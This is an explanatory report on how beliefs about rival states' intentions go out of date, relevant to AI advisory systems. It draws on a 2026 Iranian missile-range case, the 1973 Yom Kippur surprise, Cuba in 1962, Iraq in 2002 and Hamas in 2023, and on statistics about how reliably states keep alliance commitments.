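# Out-of-Date Beliefs About Rival States' Intentions in AI Strategic Advisory Systems

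## What is a stale belief about another state's intentions?

An advisory system is software, usually built around a language model, that gives officials or commanders assessments and options but does not make decisions. Governments and armed forces use such software to sort intelligence, draft plans and compare courses of action. Much of that work depends on beliefs about what other states plan to do, what they have promised and what they would fight over. Such a belief is stale if it was true when someone formed it but no longer is. Stale beliefs are hard to notice because the evidence behind them is genuine and was once sufficient.

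Iran's limit on the range of its missiles is a recent example. In 2021 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, said he had capped the range at 2,000 kilometres despite protests from military figures, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Missile Cap Died With Khamenei, Putting Europe Within Reach*. Suppose that in mid-March 2026, two weeks into the US-Israeli war with Iran, a British official had asked an advisory system whether Iran would tolerate American use of British bases. London was allowing such use for "specific and limited defensive operations" (Fortune, 2026), and one of the bases was Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. A system relying on Khamenei's statement would have judged Diego Garcia to be far beyond the declared range of Iran's missiles.

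But Khamenei had died in a strike on 28 February, and his son Mojtaba had succeeded him on 8 March. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, Barton and Niranjan, 2026) reports that on 20 March Iran fired two ballistic missiles towards Diego Garcia, about 3,800 kilometres from the nearest Iranian territory. One failed in flight and an American warship intercepted the other. The launch is real, though Iran denied it. The official in this story is invented.

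### Intentions, commitments and red lines

An intention is a plan to act in a certain way if certain circumstances arise. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of English and Chinese scholarship, argues that any theory of intentions must distinguish them from aspirations, motives, preferences and goals. The distinction matters here because a belief about a state's intentions can become outdated even when its goals haven't changed. For example, Iran's leaders may have wanted American forces out of the region for decades, and a belief about that goal could stay correct while a belief about how they plan to achieve it becomes outdated overnight.

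The political scientist Sebastian Rosato also distinguishes the plan a state has now from the plan it will have after it reconsiders. The British official's question was about the later plan. Whether a rival will tolerate an act depends on what its leaders decide after the act, so even a perfect record of their present plan might not answer the question. Scholars dispute how much outsiders can learn about either plan. Rosato called great powers' intentions inscrutable, and his article drew replies from Glaser, Kydd and colleagues in *Correspondence* (2015).

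A commitment is a state's declared or understood promise to act, or not to act, in a particular way. Khamenei's missile cap was a commitment to hold back. A red line is an act by others to which a state says, or observers believe, it would respond with force or another grave measure. Guzansky (2013) writes in *Thin Red Lines* that its purpose is to signal to an enemy a limit beyond which its actions will have consequences, and a clear line also constrains the side that draws it. Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, thinks the metaphor is bad because it implies that a state has defined limits to what it will accept. If he is right, a stored list of a rival's red lines is misleading from the start, and updating it would only partly help.

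What a state declares may differ from what its leaders privately mean, and both may differ from what they would do under pressure. In the missile case, the declaration was clear, and Iranian military officials described it as a signal to Europe that Iran was not targeting it. In private, the limit seems to have been Khamenei's policy alone, which he maintained despite reported resistance from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The limit did not hold under pressure. Michael Horowitz, a defence analyst who spoke to RFE/RL, described a state in a war of survival making short-term decisions.

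The status of Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons is less clear. Iranian officials publicly endorsed it for years, while regional analysts thought he wanted to keep Iran's nuclear intentions ambiguous, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which draws on New York Times reporting. In the autumn of 2026, clerics and politicians were openly arguing for a reversal, but President Masoud Pezeshkian still backed a peaceful doctrine, and the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council said that "no new decision" had been made. A system would be wrong to list this commitment as either in force or lapsed.

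Ignoring a rival's declarations guards against lies but does little to prevent stale beliefs, because a conclusion drawn from the rival's past behaviour can go out of date just as a promise can. CIA director John Ratcliffe, for example, does not trust the word of the leaders of America's main adversaries, according to PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026).

### Other ways of being wrong

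Some wrong beliefs were never true. An analyst who took the 2,000-kilometre figure for a technical limit was mistaken from the start. Markus Schiller, a rocket specialist at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points to the Khorramshahr, a missile that Iran first tested about ten years ago. Iran said that it had a range of 2,000 kilometres and could carry up to 1,800 kilograms, which implies that it could fly much further with a lighter warhead. Because no event made the analyst's belief false, only re-examining the original evidence would have exposed the mistake, not watching for change.

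In a deception, the source knows that a statement is false when making it. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that Iranian officials had lied about the ranges of their missiles. The cap may also have ended earlier than outsiders supposed. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, mentions an Iranian lawmaker who said, months before the war, that Khamenei had already lifted it. Isfahani works for an opposition group and is arguing for renewed attacks on Iran, so the claim needs to be treated with caution. If it is correct, outsiders' belief in the cap went stale while Khamenei was alive. The foreign minister's later assurances then prolonged that stale belief, by deception if he was lying or by mistake if he was uninformed.

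A failed forecast is also different from a stale belief, because outcomes alone do not show whether a belief was stale. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance to a launch at Diego Garcia in March 2026 may have judged Iran's intentions well, since events with that probability still happen one time in ten. Also, if both missiles had failed on the ground and nobody had noticed, a forecast of "no launch" would have looked right even though the cap no longer held.

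### Why intentions age differently from equipment

The launch taught specialists little about Iran's missiles. Asked whether it would change what they knew, Schiller answered "Not really", because observers had long seen Iran working on technology that would let it cross the threshold quickly. An assessment of the hardware from several years earlier was therefore still usable in March 2026, but an assessment of the restraint on its use no longer held within three weeks of one man's death.

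Missiles take years to develop and test, and they leave visible evidence. In *ai and expertise*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin writes that satellites can photograph missile placements, but learning about foreign decisions requires recruiting people with access to them. A leader can reverse a decision in an afternoon, and there may be no visible change until someone acts on it.

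Facts about places can go stale with terrible results, as in the American strike on a school in Minab that had once been part of a military base. But a fence around a school can at least be seen from above, while an order known only to a handful of commanders cannot, and those commanders have reasons to hide it. Even after the Diego Garcia launch, Tehran called the reports a "false flag" operation. On 31 October 2026, Mojtaba Khamenei's website published a directive to answer threats with "no geographical limit". The directive appeared in an account of a meeting that, Isfahani notes, came with no date, location or picture, so outsiders could read the new policy without knowing who had decided it or when.

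Because plans are hard to observe, people infer them from indirect evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) used 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials assessed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. The evidence strongly supported a "selective attention" thesis, which holds that political leaders rely on their own impressions of their counterparts, while intelligence services rely on the military capabilities they are organised to count. Both kinds of evidence can appear stable while a state's plans change.

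### Four dates

Any belief about intentions has several dates, which people easily confuse. The table lists them for the belief that Iran limits its missiles' range to 2,000 kilometres.

| Date | What it marks | The missile cap |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the statement | When a source spoke | 2021 (Khamenei); 26 February and 5 March 2026 (the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi) |
| Record time | When a system learned or stored the information | Different for every system |
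| Last-confirmed date | The latest evidence that the belief still held | 5 March 2026, if Araghchi's word counts as evidence |
| End of valid time | When the belief stopped holding | Unknown, but no later than 20 March 2026 |

Valid time is the period during which a fact holds in the world. An adviser most needs to know when that period ends, which is usually the hardest date to establish. The cap may have ended when the lawmaker said it had, or with Khamenei's death, or with an order shortly before the launch. Public sources give two dates even for the launch, 20 March in Binnie and colleagues and 21 March in RFE/RL. Israel confirmed the launch on 21 March and Britain on 23 March.

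Choosing the last-confirmed date also takes judgement. Araghchi described the limit as deliberate on 26 February, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran's FM says Trump has 'fallen victim to fake news'* (2026). Khamenei, who had imposed the limit, died two days later. Araghchi repeated the statement to NBC News on 5 March, when Khamenei still had no successor. A cautious analyst might refuse to count that second statement, because the leader's death is an obvious validity condition for a personal promise. A validity condition is a stated circumstance under which the belief stops applying until someone confirms it afresh.

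The easiest mistake is probably to treat a document's date as the date of the information in it. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the American intelligence community's yearly public survey of threats, guards against this by giving its information date, 14 March 2026. Someone who consulted it in early April had a document that was less than a month old but could not have covered the launch. That reader needed an estimate of revision risk, the probability that a belief has become outdated since it was last confirmed.

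### How a language model gets its information

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers train it by running an enormous collection of text through it and adjusting billions of numerical settings until the predictions improve. The effect of any text about Iranian missiles is spread across those settings, so there is no entry for the 2,000-kilometre cap that a technician could look up, correct or date. Text from after the training cutoff contributes nothing, and the model's knowledge of a given subject often ends earlier, at what is called the effective cutoff. A model whose training data ended in late 2025 would have been trained on years of statements about the cap and nothing about Khamenei's death.

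Training is usually supplemented with retrieval, in which other software searches a collection of documents, such as news reports or intelligence files, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the user's question. The model then answers using both those passages and what it learned in training. Retrieval can supply recent events without retraining if the collection contains them and the search finds them, but it does not guarantee a current belief. For example, a search on 10 March 2026 could well have found Araghchi's interview from five days before. The interview was authentic and recent, but it was no guide to what Iranian forces would do ten days later.

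### Where such systems are in use in 2026

The best-documented military system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US armed forces. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and generates courses of action. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

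Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven does. Anthropic's Claude joined the system in late 2024, and Klare writes that commanders could then use the two together to produce lists of targets by category and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) instead describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps synchronise Maven's other components, several of which are older than any large language model, and says it does not directly recommend targets. The accounts may differ mostly because Klare is describing the whole system and Defense One only one part of it. Neither account says that Claude estimates how Iran's leaders would react to a strike. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

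The Pentagon has been changing which companies' models it uses. After Anthropic refused to allow uses in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. A federal district judge ruled against the department in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for more than 3 million personnel. Vincent reports that the ChatGPT version supports unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

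NATO (2026) announced that its own version of Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, is accredited for the alliance's classified network, and supports models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Staff had built more than 50 applications into it during 2025, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). Some 550 people used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). In one exercise that spring, the system automated the responses of the opposing forces. This is a modest step towards modelling an adversary's behaviour, and if the assumptions behind those responses were out of date, officers would be practising against an enemy that no longer behaved that way.

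There is much less public evidence that agencies use language models to judge real states' intentions. The clearest case is a CIA chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times article published in The Star, describes the chatbot as helping the agency profile leaders and predict what they will do. Such a tool is directly exposed to the problem of stale beliefs, because a simulated leader can only reflect what the real one said and did up to some date. The description comes largely from agency officials and includes little about how well the tool works.

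Other CIA uses are less relevant to this question. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a tool that summarises open-source material and answers follow-up queries. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) took this to mean that the report had no human author. Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" for basic tasks, and Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

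Planning and judging intentions are harder to separate in practice than these descriptions suggest, because any course of action includes some assumption about how the other side will respond. A planner who asks software to compare three ways of using a base may never ask what the enemy intends, but the comparison will still depend on an assumption about it.

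## How have governments been misled by beliefs that were once right?

Israel's defence plans in 1973 depended on an assumption about its enemies' behaviour that had been sound when analysts first made it. Three-quarters of the army were reservists, who needed about a day to reach their units, so the plans could work only with timely warning. Egypt and Syria attacked at 1:55 p.m. on 6 October, Yom Kippur, only ten hours after Israel's prime minister had received a definite warning. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones, according to the Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a summary with translated minutes. Israel recovered and won on the battlefield, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died.

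### The assumption and the evidence for it

Before the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence relied on an assumption that Israelis came to call "the conception". According to the official inquiry (Agranat Commission, 1974), the assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, above all at the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Because Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, military intelligence judged war unlikely.

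The evidence came from inside the Egyptian government. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and an aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat, began passing documents to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in December 1970. A former military-intelligence analyst, writing for the Israeli site ICGS, recalls that in 1971 Marwan supplied minutes of Egyptian talks with Soviet leaders. Egypt's leaders did not think they could fight until Moscow sent enough MiG-23 aircraft to hit Israeli air bases, and Scud missiles that could deter Israel from bombing deep inside Egypt by threatening its cities. In *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, Oren (2023) rejects much of what the commission concluded but agrees that analysts got the assumption from Egypt's own discussions and documents.

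Events then seemed to confirm it. Sadat let the end of 1971 pass without attacking. In November 1972 Mossad sources reported that he had ordered his army to start shooting at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, which summarises the cabinet papers, reports that Eli Ze'ira, the head of military intelligence, told Prime Minister Golda Meir and her advisers that the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero". David Elazar, the chief of staff, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat could do "illogical and stupid things". Meir told her cabinet that "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". Sadat backed away in the following weeks, which made Ze'ira's estimate look right.

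### Sadat's change of plan

By then the assumption was out of date, because in late October 1972 Sadat had decided on a smaller war, using the weapons Egypt had. Gawrych, in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1996), calls it a strategy "designed to achieve political success without a military victory". Egyptian troops would cross the canal, take a strip about ten kilometres deep and try to hold it under cover of anti-aircraft missiles. Holding it for a few days might be enough to bring in the superpowers and force negotiations, according to Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017). This plan did not require Egypt to destroy Israeli airfields, so the aircraft that Israeli analysts were waiting for no longer mattered much.

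The belief therefore stopped being true more than eleven months before the war. Ze'ira's forecast of December 1972 came true even though the reasoning behind it was already out of date, which made that reasoning harder to question.

One public sign of the change was that Sadat had dismissed his war minister, Mohammed Sadeq, who objected to fighting with the weapons available, and replaced him with Ahmed Ismail. The archives' account lists this among several signs that Egypt was becoming more warlike, but nothing in its summary of the December meetings suggests that anyone asked what kind of war Ismail had agreed to fight.

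Whether Israel had better evidence than this is still in dispute, and several of the witnesses are defending their old services. In ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, a later director of the Mossad quotes Sadat telling Soviet leaders in November 1971 that he might "revive the world's interest in the problem through a limited military operation". He counts 70 significant warnings from Mossad sources. Asher (2015), in *Eyes Wide Open*, replies that to the best of his knowledge nobody in the Mossad gave the army exact information about the change of October 1972. Asher wrote his doctorate on Egypt's strategy for the war, and the analyst at ICGS supports him on this point. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the operation Sadat discussed in Moscow in early 1972 might have gone as far as the Mitla Pass, well inside Sinai. So Israel probably knew Sadat was thinking about a limited war, but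 did not learn until very late about the shallower plan that made the missing aircraft irrelevant.

It is also unclear whether Egypt had met the old condition. Oren writes that Scuds had been in Egypt since early summer 1973 and that Israeli analysts, after some argument, wrongly judged them unavailable. Marwan told the Mossad on the eve of the war that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational. An analyst who watched only for the weapons Egypt was thought to lack could still have been waiting for them when the war began.

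### The last two weeks

On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told Meir that the Syrian army was in "pre-jump positions". He had also met Israeli officials in May and August, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, and had called the status quo unsustainable without sounding an alarm. On 1 October Egypt began what it described as an exercise. Two days later Arye Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, told Meir that war seemed unlikely because the Egyptians had made "no change in their assessment of the state of forces in Sinai", according to extracts from the commission's report in *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974). Nobody at the meeting disagreed. Shalev was describing Sadat's own assessment, and the best evidence for it was about two years old.

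On the night of 4 October, Israel learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving in a hurry. Ze'ira later testified that this troubled him because he had no good explanation. But according to *'Wrong assessments'* in the Australian Jewish News, he reasoned on the 5th that "if they are about to attack, we will get better indications".

The better indications Ze'ira had in mind were to come from listening devices that Israel had planted inside Egypt. He told the commission that the devices were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong, but operators had switched them on for only a few hours in the days before the war. Scholars and former officers say that Ze'ira refused to use them earlier because he did not want to risk them over an attack he did not expect. Ze'ira denied this. Ministers who believed that the devices were working took the silence as reassurance. An indicator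 can reveal an out-of-date belief only if someone monitors it, and in this case the belief itself seems to have been the reason the devices were mostly left off.

Late on 5 October Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, met Marwan in London. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* gives Zamir's report in translation. Marwan put the chance of an attack the next day at 99 per cent and described an advance of about ten kilometres, so Meir's office received the limited plan and the date together, hours before the war began. At 08:05 the next morning Ze'ira told her that the Egyptians were "technically and operatively" ready, but he doubted that Sadat would attack. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted to call up 50,000 to 60,000 reservists and Elazar wanted 200,000. Meir sided with Elazar. The attack came four hours earlier than the army expected.

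The commission found that the conception had "in practice become obsolete" and that the men responsible for it had clung to it. Ze'ira inherited it when he took over, a year before the war, and then strengthened it. Shalev testified that he had reconsidered it from time to time, but the commissioners found no paper from his department that departed from it. They also blamed Ze'ira for promising the army that he could always give enough warning. They faulted both men for dismissing the troops on the two fronts as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria.

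If Shalev's department had kept a dated entry for the belief, a reader in September 1973 would have seen that the main documents came from 1971 and assumed a large campaign to recover Sinai. They could have noticed that Egypt had since changed its war minister, and asked for new evidence about its aims. The entry would not have contained the new plan, which nobody had reported clearly, or the date of the attack. It might even have misled the reader, because an analyst would probably have logged each of Sadat's postponements as fresh confirmation of the belief, although a leader who needed more time to prepare was just as likely to postpone an attack as one who had given up on war.

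Egypt may also have kept the belief alive on purpose. According to Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy*, an investigation by the journalist Ronen Bergman concluded that Marwan was part of an Egyptian deception, but the Mossad called the findings baseless. Bar-Joseph's *A Question of Loyalty* defends Marwan as a genuine spy. The analyst at ICGS thinks he was a double agent but still treats the documents of 1971 as authentic. So the belief was probably right at first whether or not Marwan was a double agent, though deception would help explain why it lasted.

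### Oren's case against the politicians

In *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (2022), Oren argues that the Agranat Commission blamed the wrong people, favouring Meir and Dayan over the generals who had carried out their policy. Yigael Yadin, one of the commission's five members, had asked Meir's confidants about a cabinet post hours before he agreed to serve. JTA's *Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment* had already recorded complaints that the inquiry absolved Dayan by leaving out what he did at the time.

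Oren thinks the more damaging mistake was the belief that Israel's standing army could stop an attack on both fronts without the reserves. He writes that about 36 hours before the war, the leaders had stopped relying on the "low probability" estimate and were treating war as possible. They put the regular forces on alert but did not call up reservists, partly because an election was three weeks away and partly because they thought even the worst case would be bearable. A higher estimate from the Mossad or the foreign ministry might therefore have changed little. Oren adds that Meir had already turned down the compromise over the canal that could have made war unnecessary. Quandt (2023) likewise writes that Meir "refused to consider the political alternative to war", and Kipnis (2023), who examines Henry Kissinger's secret diplomacy, calls 1973 a political failure that culminated in the war.

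The minutes of 6 October partly support Oren. With an attack expected that day, Dayan still argued for a limited call-up, and Elazar said that the regular forces would be fully deployed if the attack came within ten hours. But Oren does not clear the analysts, because he says that the conception needed constant updating and that they failed to do this. A dated file on Egypt's intentions would also not have corrected the leaders' confidence in their own army, since nobody would have looked there for a belief about Israel's strength. That confidence was well founded after the six-day victory of June 1967, but Egypt then built up the missile defences that later cost Israel so many aircraft and pilots.

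### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies issued a special estimate on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They recognized that Moscow could gain a great deal from putting nuclear missiles on the island, but judged that it probably would not, because doing so would break with Soviet practice and require Soviet leaders to accept far more risk than they had before.

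American analysts based their estimate on years of Soviet caution about placing nuclear weapons beyond Soviet control. But Nikita Khrushchev had decided in May to send the missiles, and the first had landed in Cuba before the analysts finished the estimate. Washington could hardly have detected that secret decision, but it had a better chance in mid-September, when Cuban agents and refugees began to describe convoys with very long trailers. Some of their reports arrived only after the estimate had gone out, and officials who feared losing an aircraft to the new anti-aircraft missiles had restricted spy flights over the island. A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October.

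If the judgment had been recorded with the dates of its evidence, a reader would have seen that all the evidence of Soviet caution came from before the build-up that the estimate was supposed to explain. Soviet officials were also giving assurances that September, which a careless clerk would have recorded as new confirmation. No entry could have revealed what Khrushchev decided in May. Sherman Kent, the CIA official in charge of the estimate, later argued that no method of estimating can be expected to foresee an opponent's dramatic mistake. That defence is reasonable up to a point, but John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected since August that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to protect something more valuable.

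Analysts believed that Moscow had never stationed nuclear-armed missiles outside its own territory. Historians working in German and Russian archives later found that it had briefly placed some in East Germany in 1959. This premise was wrong from the start, so checking its age would not have exposed the error.

### Iraqi weapons, 2002

The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This belief grew out of solid evidence. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors uncovered weapons programmes that Iraq had tried to hide.

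After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme that year. The belief in a stockpile was therefore about eleven years out of date by the time of the American intelligence estimate of October 2002. An early hint came in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and told inspectors that he had ordered the weapons destroyed. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, returned in November 2002, and searched until the following March without finding the stocks.

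If the estimate had included dates, a reader would have noticed that nobody had physically checked Iraq's sites for almost four years. Dates would not have helped with the newer claims, several of which had never been true. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, had invented an account of mobile biological laboratories. The CIA also mistook a shipment of aluminium tubes for uranium enrichment parts, when Iraq wanted them for rockets. Both pieces of evidence dated from around 2000 and 2001, so an old belief would have looked freshly confirmed to anyone checking only for age.

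The estimate was mostly about weapons, although analysts had inferred their existence partly from what they thought Saddam wanted. They were partly right about what he wanted, since investigators found that he hoped to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

### Hamas before October 2023

Before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli officials generally believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza in relative calm. They relied mainly on how Hamas had behaved since its eleven days of fighting with Israel in May 2021. Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023.

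This is the weakest of the four examples of a stale belief, because Hamas may never have been deterred. The Israeli army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, traced the idea of a mass assault to the years after Yahya Sinwar became the group's leader in Gaza in 2017. By that account, the belief was wrong from the start, at least for the period after 2021, and Hamas's restraint was part of its preparation. The analyst at ICGS offers the hypothesis that Hamas copied Egypt's deception of 1973, but the similarities he lists, such as exercises that dulled Israeli alertness, could have arisen without copying.

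Israel could have seen the danger more than a year in advance. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages, but officers had judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely followed the plan. Bar (2024) adds in *7 October* that the unit Israel created after 1973 to challenge prevailing assessments had shrunk and lost its relevance.

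A dated record might have made matters worse here. In September 2023 it would have shown that the belief was last confirmed only four months earlier, and an official checking for age would have found nothing to worry about. Officials needed to look harder at the evidence of May 2023, since a group preparing a surprise attack has as much reason to stay out of a small war as a group that fears Israel.

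### Why old beliefs survive new evidence

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information into what they already believe, and that much of this is rational. Evidence about other states is usually ambiguous, and nobody can make sense of it without some prior idea of what is happening. A well-supported belief should survive a single contradictory report. Scientists treat odd results the same way, and a government that revised its view of a rival after every puzzling telegram would do badly.

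Invented figures can show how the sensible habit turns into a mistake. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 5 per cent, then receives a report that is three times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, raises the chance to about 14 per cent, so the analyst is right to remain doubtful. Five such reports, if independent, would raise it to about 93 per cent. But an analyst who explains away each report before the next one arrives goes back to 5 per cent every time and never gets above 14. Egypt's exercise made the problem harder because it offered one innocent explanation for most of the troop movements, so the reports were not really independent.

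Jervis thought people go wrong when they do not notice how much a belief shapes their reading of the evidence. They then count ambiguous facts as support and grow more confident without learning anything. The same thing can happen between allies. During the 1973 war Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, complained that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves". On the last morning before the attack, Dayan was still telling colleagues that the Americans saw no preparations for war. If Cline was right, part of that American view was Israel's own assessment repeated back to it. Jervis later studied the Iraq estimate and concluded that the analysts had been far too certain, but that their main inference was the most plausible one available at the time.

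Keren Yarhi-Milo contrasts leaders, who rely on personal impressions of a rival, with intelligence agencies, which count its weapons. This contrast helps explain which evidence governments notice. Ronald Reagan, for example, came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev largely through meeting him, while American intelligence agencies were still counting Soviet weapons. Israel in 1973 was not one of her cases, but much of it fits. Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) examines why Israel misread Arab intentions when it had "ample and accurate information" about the enemy's moves. Part of the reason is that Israeli analysts judged Egypt's intentions by whether it had acquired a list of weapons, and they saw no reason to reassess those intentions while the list was incomplete.

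Meir's behaviour fits Yarhi-Milo's predictions less well. She often asked what Zamir's "friend", Marwan, thought, and the analyst at ICGS writes that Marwan sent nothing between mid-September and 4 October. Yarhi-Milo would predict that kind of reliance on one vivid source. But Hussein had come in person to warn her, and his visit did not persuade her to mobilise.

### Could anyone have done better?

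Richard Betts, another American political scientist, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence of an attack is nearly always mixed with evidence against it, and a procedure that corrects one kind of mistake tends to encourage another. If analysts warn on weaker evidence, for example, they raise more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore the warnings. Betts also thought that the worst errors usually occur among the leaders who receive the intelligence, which is close to what Oren says about Meir's government. And because people study disasters, in hindsight they notice the times a standing belief failed and overlook all the times analysts kept one and were right.

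Israel's expectation that Sadat would not attack proved correct at the end of 1971, in December 1972 and again in the spring of 1973, when Israel mobilised for a war that did not come. It was wrong only once, in October 1973. An analyst who had abandoned it in November 1972 would have understood Egypt's plans correctly, but would have had to defend that view through eleven months of peace. Before the 1967 war, Aharon Yariv, then head of Israeli military intelligence, believed that Egypt was too busy fighting in Yemen to attack. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty*, he kept an alternative explanation in reserve and changed his assessment a few days before the war began.

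Betts's argument is strongest against anyone who promises to prevent surprise. BESA Center's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) makes a related complaint about Israel, that treating 1973 as a case of missing warning makes it too easy to claim the problem is solved. The argument is weaker against recording when the evidence for a belief was gathered. This takes little effort, and in 1962, 1973 and 2002 it would have shown leaders that they were relying on old evidence, though they would still have had to decide what to do about it. The Agranat commissioners thought that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week before the war, based on the forces facing Israel, without waiting for certainty about their intentions.

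Suspicion of old beliefs can also go too far. In Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026), Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force intelligence analyst, argues that Israel learned from the shock of 1973 to treat every serious threat as existential, and so misjudged Iran in 2026. He admits that the evidence on 2026 is provisional, and a causal chain across fifty years is hard to prove. His example still points to a gap in the four cases above, which are all famous because a belief failed. They show that well-founded beliefs about a rival can expire unnoticed, but not how often this happens. Measuring the frequency would require counting the commitments and red lines that held as well as those that broke.

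## How often do commitments and red lines change, and what changes them?

Political scientists have made this kind of count for one type of commitment, the military alliance. Governments record alliances in signed, dated texts, and a war shows whether a partner keeps its promises. Red lines are much harder to count, because many have no agreed text and outsiders rarely learn whether a government meant one until somebody crosses it. The alliance figures are only a rough guide for an advisory system, because they describe promises to friends, and officials will mostly ask about rivals.

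### How often states keep alliance promises

The first statistical studies, published in the 1980s, found that states joined their allies' wars only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties apply only to a named enemy or region, and many do not require anyone to fight, so a state can stay out of an ally's war without breaking a promise. They compared each state's conduct with its specific obligations in wars between 1816 and 1945, and found that states honoured their alliances 74.5 per cent of the time.

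In *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for Norway's defence research institute, Storm (2023) describes a rule researchers have used to judge whether states kept their alliance commitments. A state kept a defence pact if it fought on its partner's side, and kept a neutrality pact if it stayed out. It broke its promise if it fought against its partner, or if it had promised help and did not come. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied this rule to the years from 1816 to 2003. By Storm's account, they found that states kept 50 per cent of their alliance commitments overall and 41 per cent of their defence pacts. After 1945 the figure was about 14 per cent.

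Much of that apparent collapse in trustworthiness comes from which wars the researchers could count. Their data include only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths in a year. Such wars became rarer after 1945 while alliances multiplied, so wars tested only 19 per cent of the alliances active between 1945 and 2003, against 53 per cent in the earlier period. NATO is missing altogether. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attacker was not a state. The data also omit alliances that deter attackers and may include weak ones repeatedly.

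With only 43 tests after 1945, small coding decisions also affect the results. In Storm's list of cases, just six count as honoured. The Arab League's defence pact appears seven times, from the Suez war of 1956 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and counts as broken every time. Another case counts as a violation because an older dataset lists New Zealand as taking no part in the Korean War. Correcting that entry alone would raise the share honoured from 14 to 16 per cent.

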